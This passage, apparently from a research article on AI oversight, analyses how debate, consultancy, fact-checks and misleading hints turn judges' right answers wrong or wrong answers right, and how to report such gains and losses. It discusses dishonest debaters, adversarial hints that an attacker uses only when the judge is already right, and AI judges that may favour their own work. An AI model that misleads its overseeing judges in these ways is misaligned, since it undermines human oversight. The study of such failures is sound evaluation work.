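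| Candidate answers | Number | Single judge right | Debate right | Largest loss rate | Smallest gain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 137 | 112 | 133 | 4% | 84% |
| Correct | 58 | 30 | 37 | 70% | 25% |

Pooling all the verdicts would give a maximum loss of 25 out of 142, or 18%. Separating correct from incorrect answers gives the same total but much tighter limits for the incorrect ones. Debate rejected at least 21 of the 25 incorrect answers that the single judge accepted, and accepted at most 4 that the single judge rejected. The limits for correct answers are very wide, since debate may have rejected anywhere from none to 21 of the 30 that the single judge accepted.

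The other two runs gave similar totals, so the result on incorrect answers doesn't depend on a single run. But debate used up to 25 model calls per candidate, while the single judge used one, and *VeRA* attributes the improvement to the extra checking as well as to the exchange of arguments. Asking the single judge 25 times might have produced some of the same gains.

### Debates with a few fact-checks

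The limits are tightest when the judge is nearly always right in one of the two conditions. A small experiment posted on an online forum is an example. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write descriptions of three fictional worlds and used 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, could read the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge couldn't read the description, but in some conditions it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a claim.

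One judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was a much smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Both judged the same transcripts with no fact-checks and with up to one, two or five. The published error rates correspond to these counts, and the limits compare each condition with no fact-checks:

| Fact-checks allowed | 70B judge: wrong verdicts | Right verdicts lost | 8B judge: wrong verdicts | Right verdicts lost |
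|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (1.9%) | | 59 (18.6%) | |
| 1 | 28 (8.8%) | 22 to 28 | 68 (21.4%) | 9 to 68 |
| 2 | 30 (9.4%) | 24 to 30 | 83 (26.1%) | 24 to 83 |
| 5 | 17 (5.3%) | 11 to 17 | 73 (23.0%) | 14 to 73 |

With one fact-check, the 70B judge lost between 22 and 28 of its 312 right verdicts, or 7% to 9%. The averages give this narrow range because the judge had only 6 wrong verdicts to correct. With two fact-checks, each judge had a net loss of 24 right verdicts, but the 8B judge started with 59 wrong verdicts, so it could have lost anywhere from 24 to 83 right ones.

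The 70B judge's losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, with 28 losses and 6 gains, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. This somewhat overstates the evidence because each question appears in three debates.

The experimenter read the transcripts in which fact-checks had turned a right verdict wrong. About 60% of the 70B judge's cases began with the checker rejecting a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. In one, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid without dispute. The text recorded the payment but didn't mention disputes, so the checker should have answered that the text didn't address the point. Instead it answered no. In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then sided with that debater. A better checker might remove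 many of the 70B judge's losses but would do less for the 8B judge. With 20 fact-checks, the 70B judge made no errors, but the experimenter ran only 39 debates that way.

The baseline here is a judge who has already read a debate, so the lost verdicts are ones the judge got right after a debate without fact-checks. The experiment includes no answers the judge gave unaided, so it can't show how many of the 312 right verdicts the judge would have reached from the question alone, or whether the debates turned any right answers wrong.

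## Splitting by whether the assistant was right instead of whether the judge was

Many studies of AI assistance divide their questions by whether the AI's advice was right, not by whether the judge was right alone. They do this to see whether people follow good advice and resist bad advice. But a judge who is wrong after bad advice might have been wrong without it, so this split doesn't show how many answers the advice changed from right to wrong.

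### Judge alone, advice and final answer

Each question has three relevant facts: whether the judge was right alone, whether the advice was right, and whether the final answer was right. Together they allow eight outcomes. The consultancy sessions on COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues ran supply all eight:

| Judge alone | Consultant argued for | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
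|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 121 | 14 (lost) | 135 |
| Right | The wrong answer | 69 | 71 (lost) | 140 |
| Wrong | The right answer | 62 (gained) | 21 | 83 |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 17 (gained) | 73 | 90 |

All 85 losses are in the top two rows, which are the known items, and all 79 gains are in the bottom two, which are the unknown items. Most losses followed wrong advice, but 14 happened when the consultant agreed with the judge's right answer, and 17 gains happened when the consultant defended the judge's wrong answer.

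Splitting results only by whether the consultant was right mixes questions the judge gets right alone with questions it gets wrong alone. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Both are net changes, like the overall average. Under wrong advice, the judge went from right to wrong in 71 sessions and from wrong to right in 17, a net loss of 54.

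Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take the judge's first answer into account. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who started out wrong and received right advice ended up right, which in the table is 62 out of 83 cases, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who started out right and received wrong advice kept the right answer, which is 69 out of 140 cases, or 49%.

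Relative AI reliance is therefore the gain rate under right advice, and one minus relative self-reliance is the loss rate under wrong advice. Neither measure uses the rows in which the consultant agreed with the judge. That makes sense for studying reliance, since a judge who abandons a right answer that the consultant endorses isn't relying on the consultant. But those 14 answers still ended up wrong, and the overall loss rate has to include them:

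loss rate = (share of known items with wrong advice) × (1 − relative self-reliance) + (share with right advice) × (loss rate under right advice)

For these judges, that is 0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.10, or about 31%.

### Fact-checkers who saw different parts of an AI's work

Many experiments can't use these measures because each person answers only once, with or without the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a large experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. People judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence. Its confidence was the share of repeated runs that agreed on the verdict.

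The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences unaided or with some part of the assistant's output. One group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, which is a simple debate.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, assistant right | Accuracy, assistant wrong | Accuracy overall |
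|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy.)

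Reasoning and a verdict helped raters most when the assistant was right, by about 15 points, and hurt them most when it was wrong, by about 16 points, so the two effects largely cancelled. Evidence without a verdict helped by only 8 points when the assistant was right, but it did no visible harm when the assistant was wrong, so it helped more overall.

A likely reason is that raters who see only quotations have no verdict to copy and must work out for themselves what the quotations imply. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the evidence may be sound even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it.

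The advantage of evidence alone is less certain than it looks in the table. It beat no assistance (p = .023), but it was one of nine forms of assistance, and its lead over the full output could be chance. When the team offered raters a bonus for accuracy, evidence no longer made a significant difference (72.4% against 68.9%, p = .348). The harm from a wrong verdict with reasoning is much better established (p < .001), and it persisted when raters could earn the bonus.

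The ranking also depends on how often the assistant is right. If raters reacted the same way on other sentences, the full output would beat evidence alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of assistance beat evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

In this experiment, splitting the results by whether the assistant was right gives a range for the loss rate, but not the rate itself. With the full output, overall accuracy rose by 2.5 points. That alone doesn't show whether there were any losses. But on sentences where the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45%, so raters must have lost at least a quarter of the right answers they would have given there without the output. With evidence alone, accuracy on those sentences was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without it, which fits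 any loss rate from 0% to 59%. "No harm when the assistant is wrong" therefore means only that raters gained at least as many right answers as they lost.

### What counts as wrong advice

Jain and colleagues classified the assistant as right or wrong by its final verdict, not by whether the information it showed was correct. They acknowledge this as another limitation and say that checking the information itself would measure over-reliance more accurately.

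The problem is worst for evidence-only assistance, which did best. Raters who saw only evidence never saw the verdict that put a sentence in the "assistant wrong" group. They may have resisted misleading evidence, which would show good judgment, or the evidence may not have been misleading, in which case the label didn't describe the help they received.

A similar mismatch affects *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested people on reading comprehension, general knowledge, reasoning and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. One group answered unaided. Before answering, a second group saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The third condition was called subtask delegation. People helped with the parts of a question on which the model was unsure, and the model then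 assembled the final answer.

The reliance analysis uses 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, 46 that it answered correctly and 76 that it didn't:

| Model's own answer | Questions | Unaided | With two suggestions | Change in points (95% interval) | With subtask delegation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) | 35.8% | −7.7 (−19.3 to 3.9) |
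| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) | 20.5% | +1.2 (−6.2 to 8.7) |

Xu and colleagues interpret the first pair of changes as over-reliance, because the two suggestions helped significantly when the model was right (p = 0.006) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.213). However, accuracy didn't fall when the model was wrong, and if anything it rose. The 12-point difference between the two changes is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 26 points, assuming the two groups of questions are independent.

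People adopted a suggestion in 77% of cases when the model was right and in 61% when it was wrong. In the wrong cases, the people who adopted a suggestion were still correct 22% of the time, so some of those suggestions must have been right. This is possible because "right" and "wrong" describe the model's most common answer over 20 runs, while people saw two suggestions, either of which could be correct.

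Even with perfect labels, these 76 questions would be weak evidence about whether people keep their right answers. Unaided people got only 19.3% of the questions right, so they had few right answers to keep. They could have abandoned all of them without contradicting the averages.

### Another person's answer in place of the judge's own

When nobody answers the same question both with and without advice, researchers can still check whether people with advice got questions wrong that others got right unaided. Xu and colleagues did this for the full low-confidence set of 191 questions, this time counting the advice as wrong only if neither suggestion was correct. They found 15 questions that most unaided people got right and most people with the suggestions got wrong. Some of these questions were tedious, and people may have relied on the suggestions to avoid the work.

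On another 18 questions, both suggestions were wrong but most people who saw them were right. The unaided majority may also have got some of these right. So between 15 and 33 of the questions that the unaided majority got right came with wrong advice, and the loss rate on them is between 45% and 100%.

That looks alarming, but chance inflates it, because with only about three people per question in each group, majorities change easily.

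Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Before issuing one, courts are supposed to check that the plaintiff's papers meet certain requirements. The team built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that checks whether a debt collection case meets each of seven requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, giving 204 case reviews in each group.

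The assisted students were right more often, by 5.3 points on the average requirement, and took about a quarter less time. To measure over-reliance, the team looked only at cases in which the assistant was wrong. They say they counted those in which an assisted student accepted the mistake and an unassisted student got the requirement right. The chart's caption describes a slightly different measure, which compares the total number of the assistant's mistakes that assisted students corrected with the total number of the same cases that unassisted students got right.

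Comparing totals and counting case by case can give quite different answers. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20 cases, of which unassisted students get 15 right and assisted students get 13 right. Comparing totals suggests that two right answers were lost to over-reliance. The true number could be anything from two to seven, because assisted students might also have correctly answered some of the five cases that unassisted students got wrong. A case-by-case count would find every such loss, but it would add false ones. If a second group of unassisted students also had a 75% chance of getting each case right, they would miss about 4 of the first group's 15, and all 4 would be counted as losses from over-reliance even though neither group had used the assistant.

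Worledge and colleagues report that students over-relied on the assistant across the requirements, but in few cases for each, and that assisted students caught most of its mistakes. Their published accuracies imply that the assistant was wrong in roughly 100 of 1,428 recommendations (seven requirements in each of 204 reviews), so students had few chances to over-rely on it.

In this study, the plain accuracies set tighter limits than the reliance analysis. Unassisted students made about 165 errors in 1,428 decisions, and assisted students made about 90. Even if all 90 were on decisions that unassisted students got right, the loss rate would be about 7%. At least 75 of the 165 errors became right answers, so the gain rate is at least 45%. These limits cover every loss, including any that occurred when the assistant was right.

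### Debates about right and wrong proposals

In a debate between assigned sides, one adviser is always right and the other wrong, so an experimenter can't split the results by whether the advice was right, but can split them by whether the answer under discussion is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does this with the same five model pairings as *When does debate help a weak judge?* One model, the proposer, writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle and defends its answer. A critic may agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct.

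On three of the five pairings, debate cut the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. That matters if the verdicts serve as rewards for training, since accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake. But the figure doesn't reveal how many wrong proposals the judge was already rejecting, or how many of those correct rejections survived the debate. Here are three hypothetical judges, each facing 100 wrong proposals, for whom debate reduces wrong acceptances by ten:

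| Wrongly accepted before | Wrongly accepted after debate | Correctly rejected before | Most that debate could have spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 88 | 2 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The same ten-point improvement allows a loss rate of at most 2% for the first judge and up to 100% for the last.

The 7.3 to 10.0 points are also hard to interpret because they are measured against consultancy, in which the judge has already read the proposer's defence of its answer. Elasky and colleagues found that such one-sided defences make judges more likely to accept both right and wrong proposals. Consultancy may therefore have caused some of the wrong acceptances that debate removed.

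An appendix comes closer to an unaided baseline. It compares judges who saw only the proposed answer with judges who also saw the critic's opening. The changes in the share of proposals accepted, in percentage points, were:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Right proposals | Wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
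| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Debate helped only the first three pairings. Surprisingly, the critic's opening made Opus 4.5 accept more wrong proposals than when it saw the answer alone, although debate reduced wrong acceptances compared with consultancy. Opus 4.5 must have lost at least 8.5% of its verdicts on wrong proposals. That is only about four verdicts, because Opus 4.6 solved about 60% of the 120 puzzles and left about 48 wrong proposals, so the loss could easily be chance. For the first two judges, the minimum loss is zero on both right and wrong proposals, but the true loss is unknown.

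Elasky and colleagues do give one figure based on paired verdicts. On the three pairings that debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rounds of rebuttal in 94% to 99% of cases. The rebuttals therefore changed at most 6% of verdicts, gains and losses combined. The team's public code includes saved experiment outputs, so other researchers could probably pair verdicts the same way to compare debate with the answer alone.

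### Which question each split answers

Splitting by whether the assistant was right shows how people respond to good and bad advice, which helps in deciding how to present it. Splitting by whether the judge was right alone shows how often the whole protocol turned the judge's right answers into wrong ones. This loss rate depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong, so it can be very different for the same judge with different assistants.

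The COVID-19 judges illustrate this. Suppose they reacted to every consultant exactly as they did in the experiment, and only the consultant's accuracy changed:

| Consultant argues for the wrong answer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Loss rate | Gain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 75% | 49% | 31% | 47% |
| One time in ten | 75% | 49% | 14% | 69% |

The reliance measures stay the same while the loss rate falls by more than half. This is the best argument for collecting the reliance measures, since experimenters usually make a consultant argue for the wrong answer far more often than they would expect an assistant to in ordinary use.

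The prediction assumes that the consultant is equally likely to be wrong on known and unknown items. But assistants and judges often struggle with the same questions, so more of the wrong advice would fall on unknown items and the loss rate would be lower. People's reactions can also change with practice. Once Jain and colleagues' raters had practiced, evidence alone no longer helped them, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were unaided.

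With a consultant that is wrong one time in ten, about two thirds of the predicted losses would occur when its advice was right. In many of those cases, the judge's original answer might have been a lucky guess that the judge would have changed anyway. A study that looked for harm only where the advice was wrong would leave out all of these losses.

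## How the share of known items changes which method looks best

Debates on the same technology questions raised people's accuracy and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, largely because the people started with far fewer right answers. The share of known items can also decide which of two methods looks better for a single judge. If one method corrects more wrong answers than the other but also turns more right answers wrong, it does better when most items are unknown and worse when most are known.

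### A hint about the verdict

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges the record of another AI agent's work on a task, along with tools for checking whether the agent had succeeded. Each judge assessed every record three times, and the majority verdict served as its unaided answer. The judge then assessed the record three more times with a one-sentence hint claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The hint was therefore correct only when the judge's unaided answer was wrong.

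For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hint corrected 30% of wrong verdicts and spoiled 18% of right ones. The researchers then added a line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews and to decide from the evidence. This cautionary instruction cut the gain rate to 12% and the loss rate to 5%. Here is the net change, in points, that those rates imply for different shares of known items:

| Known items | Hint alone | Hint with the instruction |
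|---|---|---|
| 20% | +20.4 | +8.6 |
| 40% | +10.8 | +5.2 |
| 60% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| 80% | −8.4 | −1.6 |

On a graph, these would be two falling straight lines, with the line for the hint alone nearly three times as steep. They cross at about 58% known, because adding the instruction lowers the gain rate by 18 points and the loss rate by 13 points, and 18 ÷ (18 + 13) is 0.58. By the break-even formula, the hint alone starts to lower accuracy at 62.5% known, and the hint with the instruction at about 71%. Above about 71%, the judge would do better with no hint.

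Brown and colleagues say that their safeguards often reduced helpful changes by more than harmful ones. This is true of the instruction when measured in percentage points, but the instruction removed a larger proportion of the losses (72%) than of the gains (60%). Whether to use it depends on the share of items the judge already gets right, so neither comparison is enough to decide.

A second pass, which overturned failing verdicts that didn't cite a specific failure, gave a gain rate of 29% and a loss rate of 16%. With this option included, the hint alone is best when the share of known items is below 33%, the second pass is best from there to about 61%, and the instruction is best above that. Two other safeguards, a checklist of evidence and a set of judging rules drawn from past runs, aren't best at any share.

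The 58% crossing point is uncertain because it depends on rates for the hint that don't match the detailed counts. Sonnet 4.6 was right on about 75% of items unaided. At that share, the rates above predict that the hint alone loses 5.9 points, but in the detailed counts it spoiled 78 of 731 right verdicts (11%) and corrected 81 of 247 wrong ones (33%), a net gain of 0.3 points. Brown and colleagues don't explain why these rates differ from the 18% and 30%. If the detailed counts are right and the instruction's rates stay the same, the lines cross when about 79% of items are known, instead of 58%.

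### When the hint can agree with the judge

In this experiment, the share of known items is also the share of wrong hints, so when 80% of items are known, 80% of hints are wrong. A real reviewer would often agree with the judge, and might be right much more often than these hints are.

Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on both known and unknown items, and a hint that agrees with the judge changes nothing. When 80% of items are known, the hint alone would raise accuracy by 1.9 points, and the hint with the instruction would raise it by 1.1. This reverses the order in the table, and the two gains are equal when about 85% of items are known. Anyone deciding whether to add the instruction therefore needs to know how reliable the reviewer is as well as how accurate the judge is.

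### Three libraries of written instructions

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared AI agents on office tasks with and without libraries of skills, the written instructions that Zhang and Long also studied. They scored whether the agent itself completed the task, with no judge whose answer a protocol was meant to improve, so this is not an oversight experiment. But gains and losses can be counted the same way if the tasks that the agent solves without skills are treated as known items.

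On 94 questions about US Treasury documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68 without skills. Tank and Nama then gave it three libraries, each written by a different procedure from the same analysis of earlier failures:

| Procedure for writing the library | Gained | Lost | Net | Gain rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 10 | 2 | +8 | 38% | 3% |
| Tank and Nama's | 11 | 4 | +7 | 42% | 6% |
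| OpenAI's | 12 | 7 | +5 | 46% | 10% |

Among the libraries, OpenAI's procedure ranks first by gains and Anthropic's ranks last, but the order reverses when they are ranked by net effect. If the rates of gain and loss stayed the same, OpenAI's would also have the best net effect when the agent solved fewer than about 47% of the tasks alone. Anthropic's would have the best net effect above about 57%, and Tank and Nama's would have the best between those two percentages.

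This evidence is too weak to justify choosing a library. The study made 18 comparisons between an agent with a library and the same agent without one. Only three net effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, all for Sonnet 4.6 on a set of spreadsheet tasks. The three effects in the table were not among them. The net effect of +8 had a p-value of 0.039 before correction and 0.69 after it. Each condition also ran only once per task, so random variation could account for several of the gains and losses.

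Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 losses on spreadsheet tasks to the grading software rather than the agent, because the software could not evaluate some correct formulas.

### Whether the two rates stay fixed

All these projections assume that a method's gain and loss rates stay the same when the share of known items changes. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2016) states this assumption formally for medical treatments. For a judge, it means that once we know whether the judge gets an item right alone, knowing which question set the item came from doesn't help predict whether the judge will get it right with the protocol.

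The assumption is safe if the mix changes only because someone draws more known or unknown items at random from the same pool. Each group then contains the same kinds of items as before, so the rates stay the same on average. It is much less safe for a new set of questions. The detailed counts from Brown and colleagues allow a test, by using Sonnet 4.6's overall rates (11% and 33%) to predict the hint's effect on each of the five task sets:

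| Task set | Known items | Loss rate | Gain rate | Predicted net change (points) | Actual net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising files | 97 of 129 (75%) | 10% | 75% | +0.1 | +10.9 |
| Databases | 57 of 82 (70%) | 26% | 60% | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Web research | 110 of 156 (71%) | 27% | 74% | +2.1 | +2.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 74 of 111 (67%) | 18% | 0% | +3.8 | −11.7 |
| Fixing software bugs | 393 of 500 (79%) | 3% | 7% | −1.4 | −0.4 |

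The fixed-rates assumption fails badly here. The hint did the most damage on the command-line tasks and corrected none of the 37 wrong verdicts there, whereas fixed rates would have produced the largest improvement on those tasks because they had the smallest share of known items. That share varied by only about 12 points across the task sets, while the gain rate ranged from 0% to 75%.

Part of the reason may be that Sonnet 4.6 had produced the work it judged on the command-line and bug-fixing tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that it may favour its own work. They also suggest that judges are harder to mislead when they can settle a question by running a test.

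The rates measured with one judge don't apply to another either. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 76% of items unaided, about the same as Sonnet 4.6, but the hint turned 38% of its right verdicts wrong and corrected 65% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 14 points.

Rates could also change systematically with difficulty. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that when models revise their own answers without outside help, stronger models have more trouble correcting their errors because those errors are "deeper". If that also applies to judges who receive advice, the gain rate will fall as the judge improves, and projections from a weak judge to a strong one will overstate the gain.

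The rates may also change because questions that are too hard for the judge may be too hard for the adviser. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative alternative on questions chosen to be beyond the judge's ability, with stronger models as advisers. Like stories that the judge can't read, these questions leave few known items on which to measure losses, so a protocol that wins such a comparison could still do worse where the judge already knows most of the answers.

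To check the assumption, an experimenter could run one judge and one protocol on question sets of different difficulty and see whether the gain and loss rates from one set predict the net change on another. A second test would keep the questions fixed and change the judge. If the rates vary with difficulty, the experimenter can calculate them separately for easy, medium and hard questions and weight the results by the mix expected in use. Another judge's accuracy would measure difficulty better than the tested judge's first answers, because luck affects those answers.

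### Whether a loss should count for more than a gain

If all errors are equally bad and the test questions match those in actual use, the best method is the one with the highest net change in accuracy, because it leaves the fewest errors. Giving losses extra weight can't improve the choice and may make it worse. In the 200-question example, the protocol corrected 28 of the judge's wrong answers and spoiled 24 right ones, which reduced the judge's errors from 40 to 36. If each loss counted as 1.2 gains, the losses would total 28.8 and outweigh the 28 gains. The protocol would be rejected, and the judge would make 40 errors instead of 36.

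Statisticians have had the same argument about medical treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base decisions on what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. They point out that nobody can observe that outcome. AI judges can answer the same question with and without a protocol, so this is less of a problem for them, but the objection to accepting more errors overall still applies.

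Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, separate two meanings of harm. In the first sense, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better without it. In the second, a treatment is harmful if it gives worse expected results for patients like that one. They argue that a doctor can meet the standard of care while causing harm in the first sense. By analogy, a protocol that improves a judge's accuracy on every recognisable type of question is harmless in the second sense, even if it makes the judge get some questions wrong that it would have got right alone.

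In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend unequal weights against an example in which a Russian roulette player must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. If the two outcomes are independent, then in 14% of cases the lower risk saves a player who would have died under the higher one, and in 12% it kills a player who would have lived. Someone who gives a life saved half the weight of a life lost would therefore choose the higher risk, which is absurd.

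Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look different when a court decides whether to require cash bail. Bail might prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants and cause the rearrest of 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A court could reasonably give more weight to the rearrests that bail causes than to those it prevents. They prove that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the preferences cover both what happens and what would have happened otherwise. This rebuts the charge that unequal weights are incoherent, but it doesn't show that they are right for a judge's errors.

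Weighting losses is easiest to defend when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) used a model based on trial data to choose drug doses, and report that their method found doses that were much less harmful and no less effective. Two of the libraries that Tank and Nama tested on spreadsheet tasks offer a similar choice. Both had a net gain of 43 tasks, but one lost 16 tasks and the other lost 20.

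With unequal weights, two averages are no longer enough to rank methods in general. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) demonstrates this for treatment decisions. An oversight experiment can avoid the problem by recording paired answers. The weighted net change is then:

(1 − *a*) × gain rate − weight × *a* × loss rate

If each loss counts double, the crossing point between the hint alone and the hint with the instruction moves from 58% known to 41%.

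Often, though, the harm an error does depends on its type and not on what the judge would have said alone. Approving faulty software may be much worse than rejecting sound software. On the web research tasks, false hints made the judges reject 53% of the good work they had correctly accepted, but accept only 14% of the flawed work they had correctly rejected. An experimenter can weight each type of final error separately without giving losses any extra weight.

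The case for weighting losses is stronger if someone may be trying to mislead the judge. Brown and colleagues calculated the effect of an attacker using the hint only when the judge was already right, so that it could never correct a mistake. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%, and Opus 4.7's from 76.3% to 47.0%. This is a worst case, since the attacker would have to know which verdicts were right. The size of the drop would depend only on the share of known items and the loss rate.

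## How to report gains and losses

Projecting a result to other questions, or giving losses extra weight, requires numbers that many papers leave out, though most experimenters already have them. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted gains and losses when one AI model rewrote another's instructions, and point out that these counts come from evaluations researchers run anyway. The main extra work in the procedure below is a second unaided run.

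### The procedure

1. **Define a known item before running the protocol.** Write down how many unaided runs each question gets and how many of them the judge must get right. The rule matters: in the example with 40 coin-toss questions, a stricter one cut the known items from 77 to about 48. An experimenter who picks the rule afterwards can pick the more flattering loss rate. The definition should also cover missing answers. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FINEXAM-10K*, score unreadable or cut-off answers as wrong, whereas Mitra and Mahmud drop questions that the model's provider blocked. Under the first rule, a formatting failure on a known item counts as a loss, so report those cases separately.
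2. **Record the unaided and assisted answers of the same judge to the same question.**
3. **Publish all four counts:** right both times, lost, gained, and wrong both times.
4. **Give the loss rate and the gain rate, each with its denominator and a 95% interval.**
5. **Run the judge unaided a second time and publish the same counts,** because some answers change with no protocol at all. Human judges need a control group instead.
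6. **Give the net change at the observed share of known items and at other shares named in advance.** For rates split by difficulty, Lin and colleagues offer a way to grade the questions. They use the answers of 17 models, and leave out the model whose results they are reporting.
7. **Release one row per judgment,** with the judge, the question, every answer and whether each was right. The row can leave out sensitive text. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, published their judges' votes on online comments without the comments themselves.

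### The 200-question example, filled in

Suppose the judge in the 200-question example answers everything a second time without the protocol. It gets 6 of its 160 known items wrong and 6 of its 40 unknown items right. The full report would look like this:

| | Known items | Unknown items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right with the protocol | 136 | 28 (gained) | 164 |
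| Wrong with the protocol | 24 (lost) | 12 | 36 |
| Share changed with the protocol | 15% (10% to 21%) | 70% (55% to 82%) | 26% |
| Changed in the second unaided run | 6 lost | 6 gained | 12 |
| Share changed in that run | 4% (2% to 8%) | 15% (7% to 29%) | 6% |
| Excess over that run | 18 lost, 11% (5% to 18%) | 22 gained, 55% (32% to 78%) | |
| Net change | | | +4 questions, or +2 points (−5 to +9) |
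| Projected net change if 50% are known | | | +21.9 points |
| Projected net change if 90% are known | | | −4.6 points |

The net change is +4 whether we count all the changes (28 − 24) or only the excess (22 − 18), because the second unaided run lost as many answers as it gained. The projections use the excess rates, so they are less extreme than the +27.5 and −6.5 points that the raw rates gave for the same shares.

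The intervals for the excess depend on how many questions went wrong both with the protocol and in the second unaided run, which can't be determined from the table. The intervals above assume no overlap, which makes them as wide as possible. If all 6 known items lost in the second run were also among the 24 lost with the protocol, the interval for the excess loss would narrow to about 6% to 16%. Anyone with the item-level records could calculate the correct interval.

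### Three denominators

The 24 losses can be correctly reported as 12% of all items, 15% of known items or 46% of changed answers. The first percentage measures how much the losses reduce accuracy, and the second measures how likely the judge is to lose a right answer. The third is the easiest to misread, because it depends heavily on how much the judge knew at the start. With the same loss and gain rates, 18% of the changes would be for the worse if the judge had known half the items, and 66% if it had known nine tenths.

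In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged nine AI models' verdicts on tasks such as spotting harmful replies and detecting AI-written text. The scripted challenges ranged from "are you sure?" to a claim that three reviewers all disagreed. Between 56% and 63% of the resulting verdict changes were for the worse, rising to 70% when another AI model argued with the judge over several turns. The researchers conclude that the judges' tendency to give in outweighs any accurate reassessment.

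More changes for the worse than for the better does mean that the challenges did net damage. It doesn't follow that the judges gave up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The challenges pushed against whatever the judge had said first, so a judge that gave in at random would mostly lose right answers simply because it had more of them. If it started out 80% right, 80% of its changes would be for the worse. The last column below shows what a 60% figure would imply at different starting accuracies:

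| Starting accuracy | Changes for the worse if the judge gives in at random | Gain rate ÷ loss rate if 60% of changes are for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.7 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 70% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 80% | 2.7 |

If the judges' starting accuracy was 80%, they would have corrected wrong verdicts at nearly three times the rate at which they changed right ones to wrong, so they would be quite good at telling sound challenges from unsound ones. If it was 60%, they couldn't tell them apart at all. The Meta team picked borderline items for most of the datasets, so a starting accuracy well below 80% is plausible.

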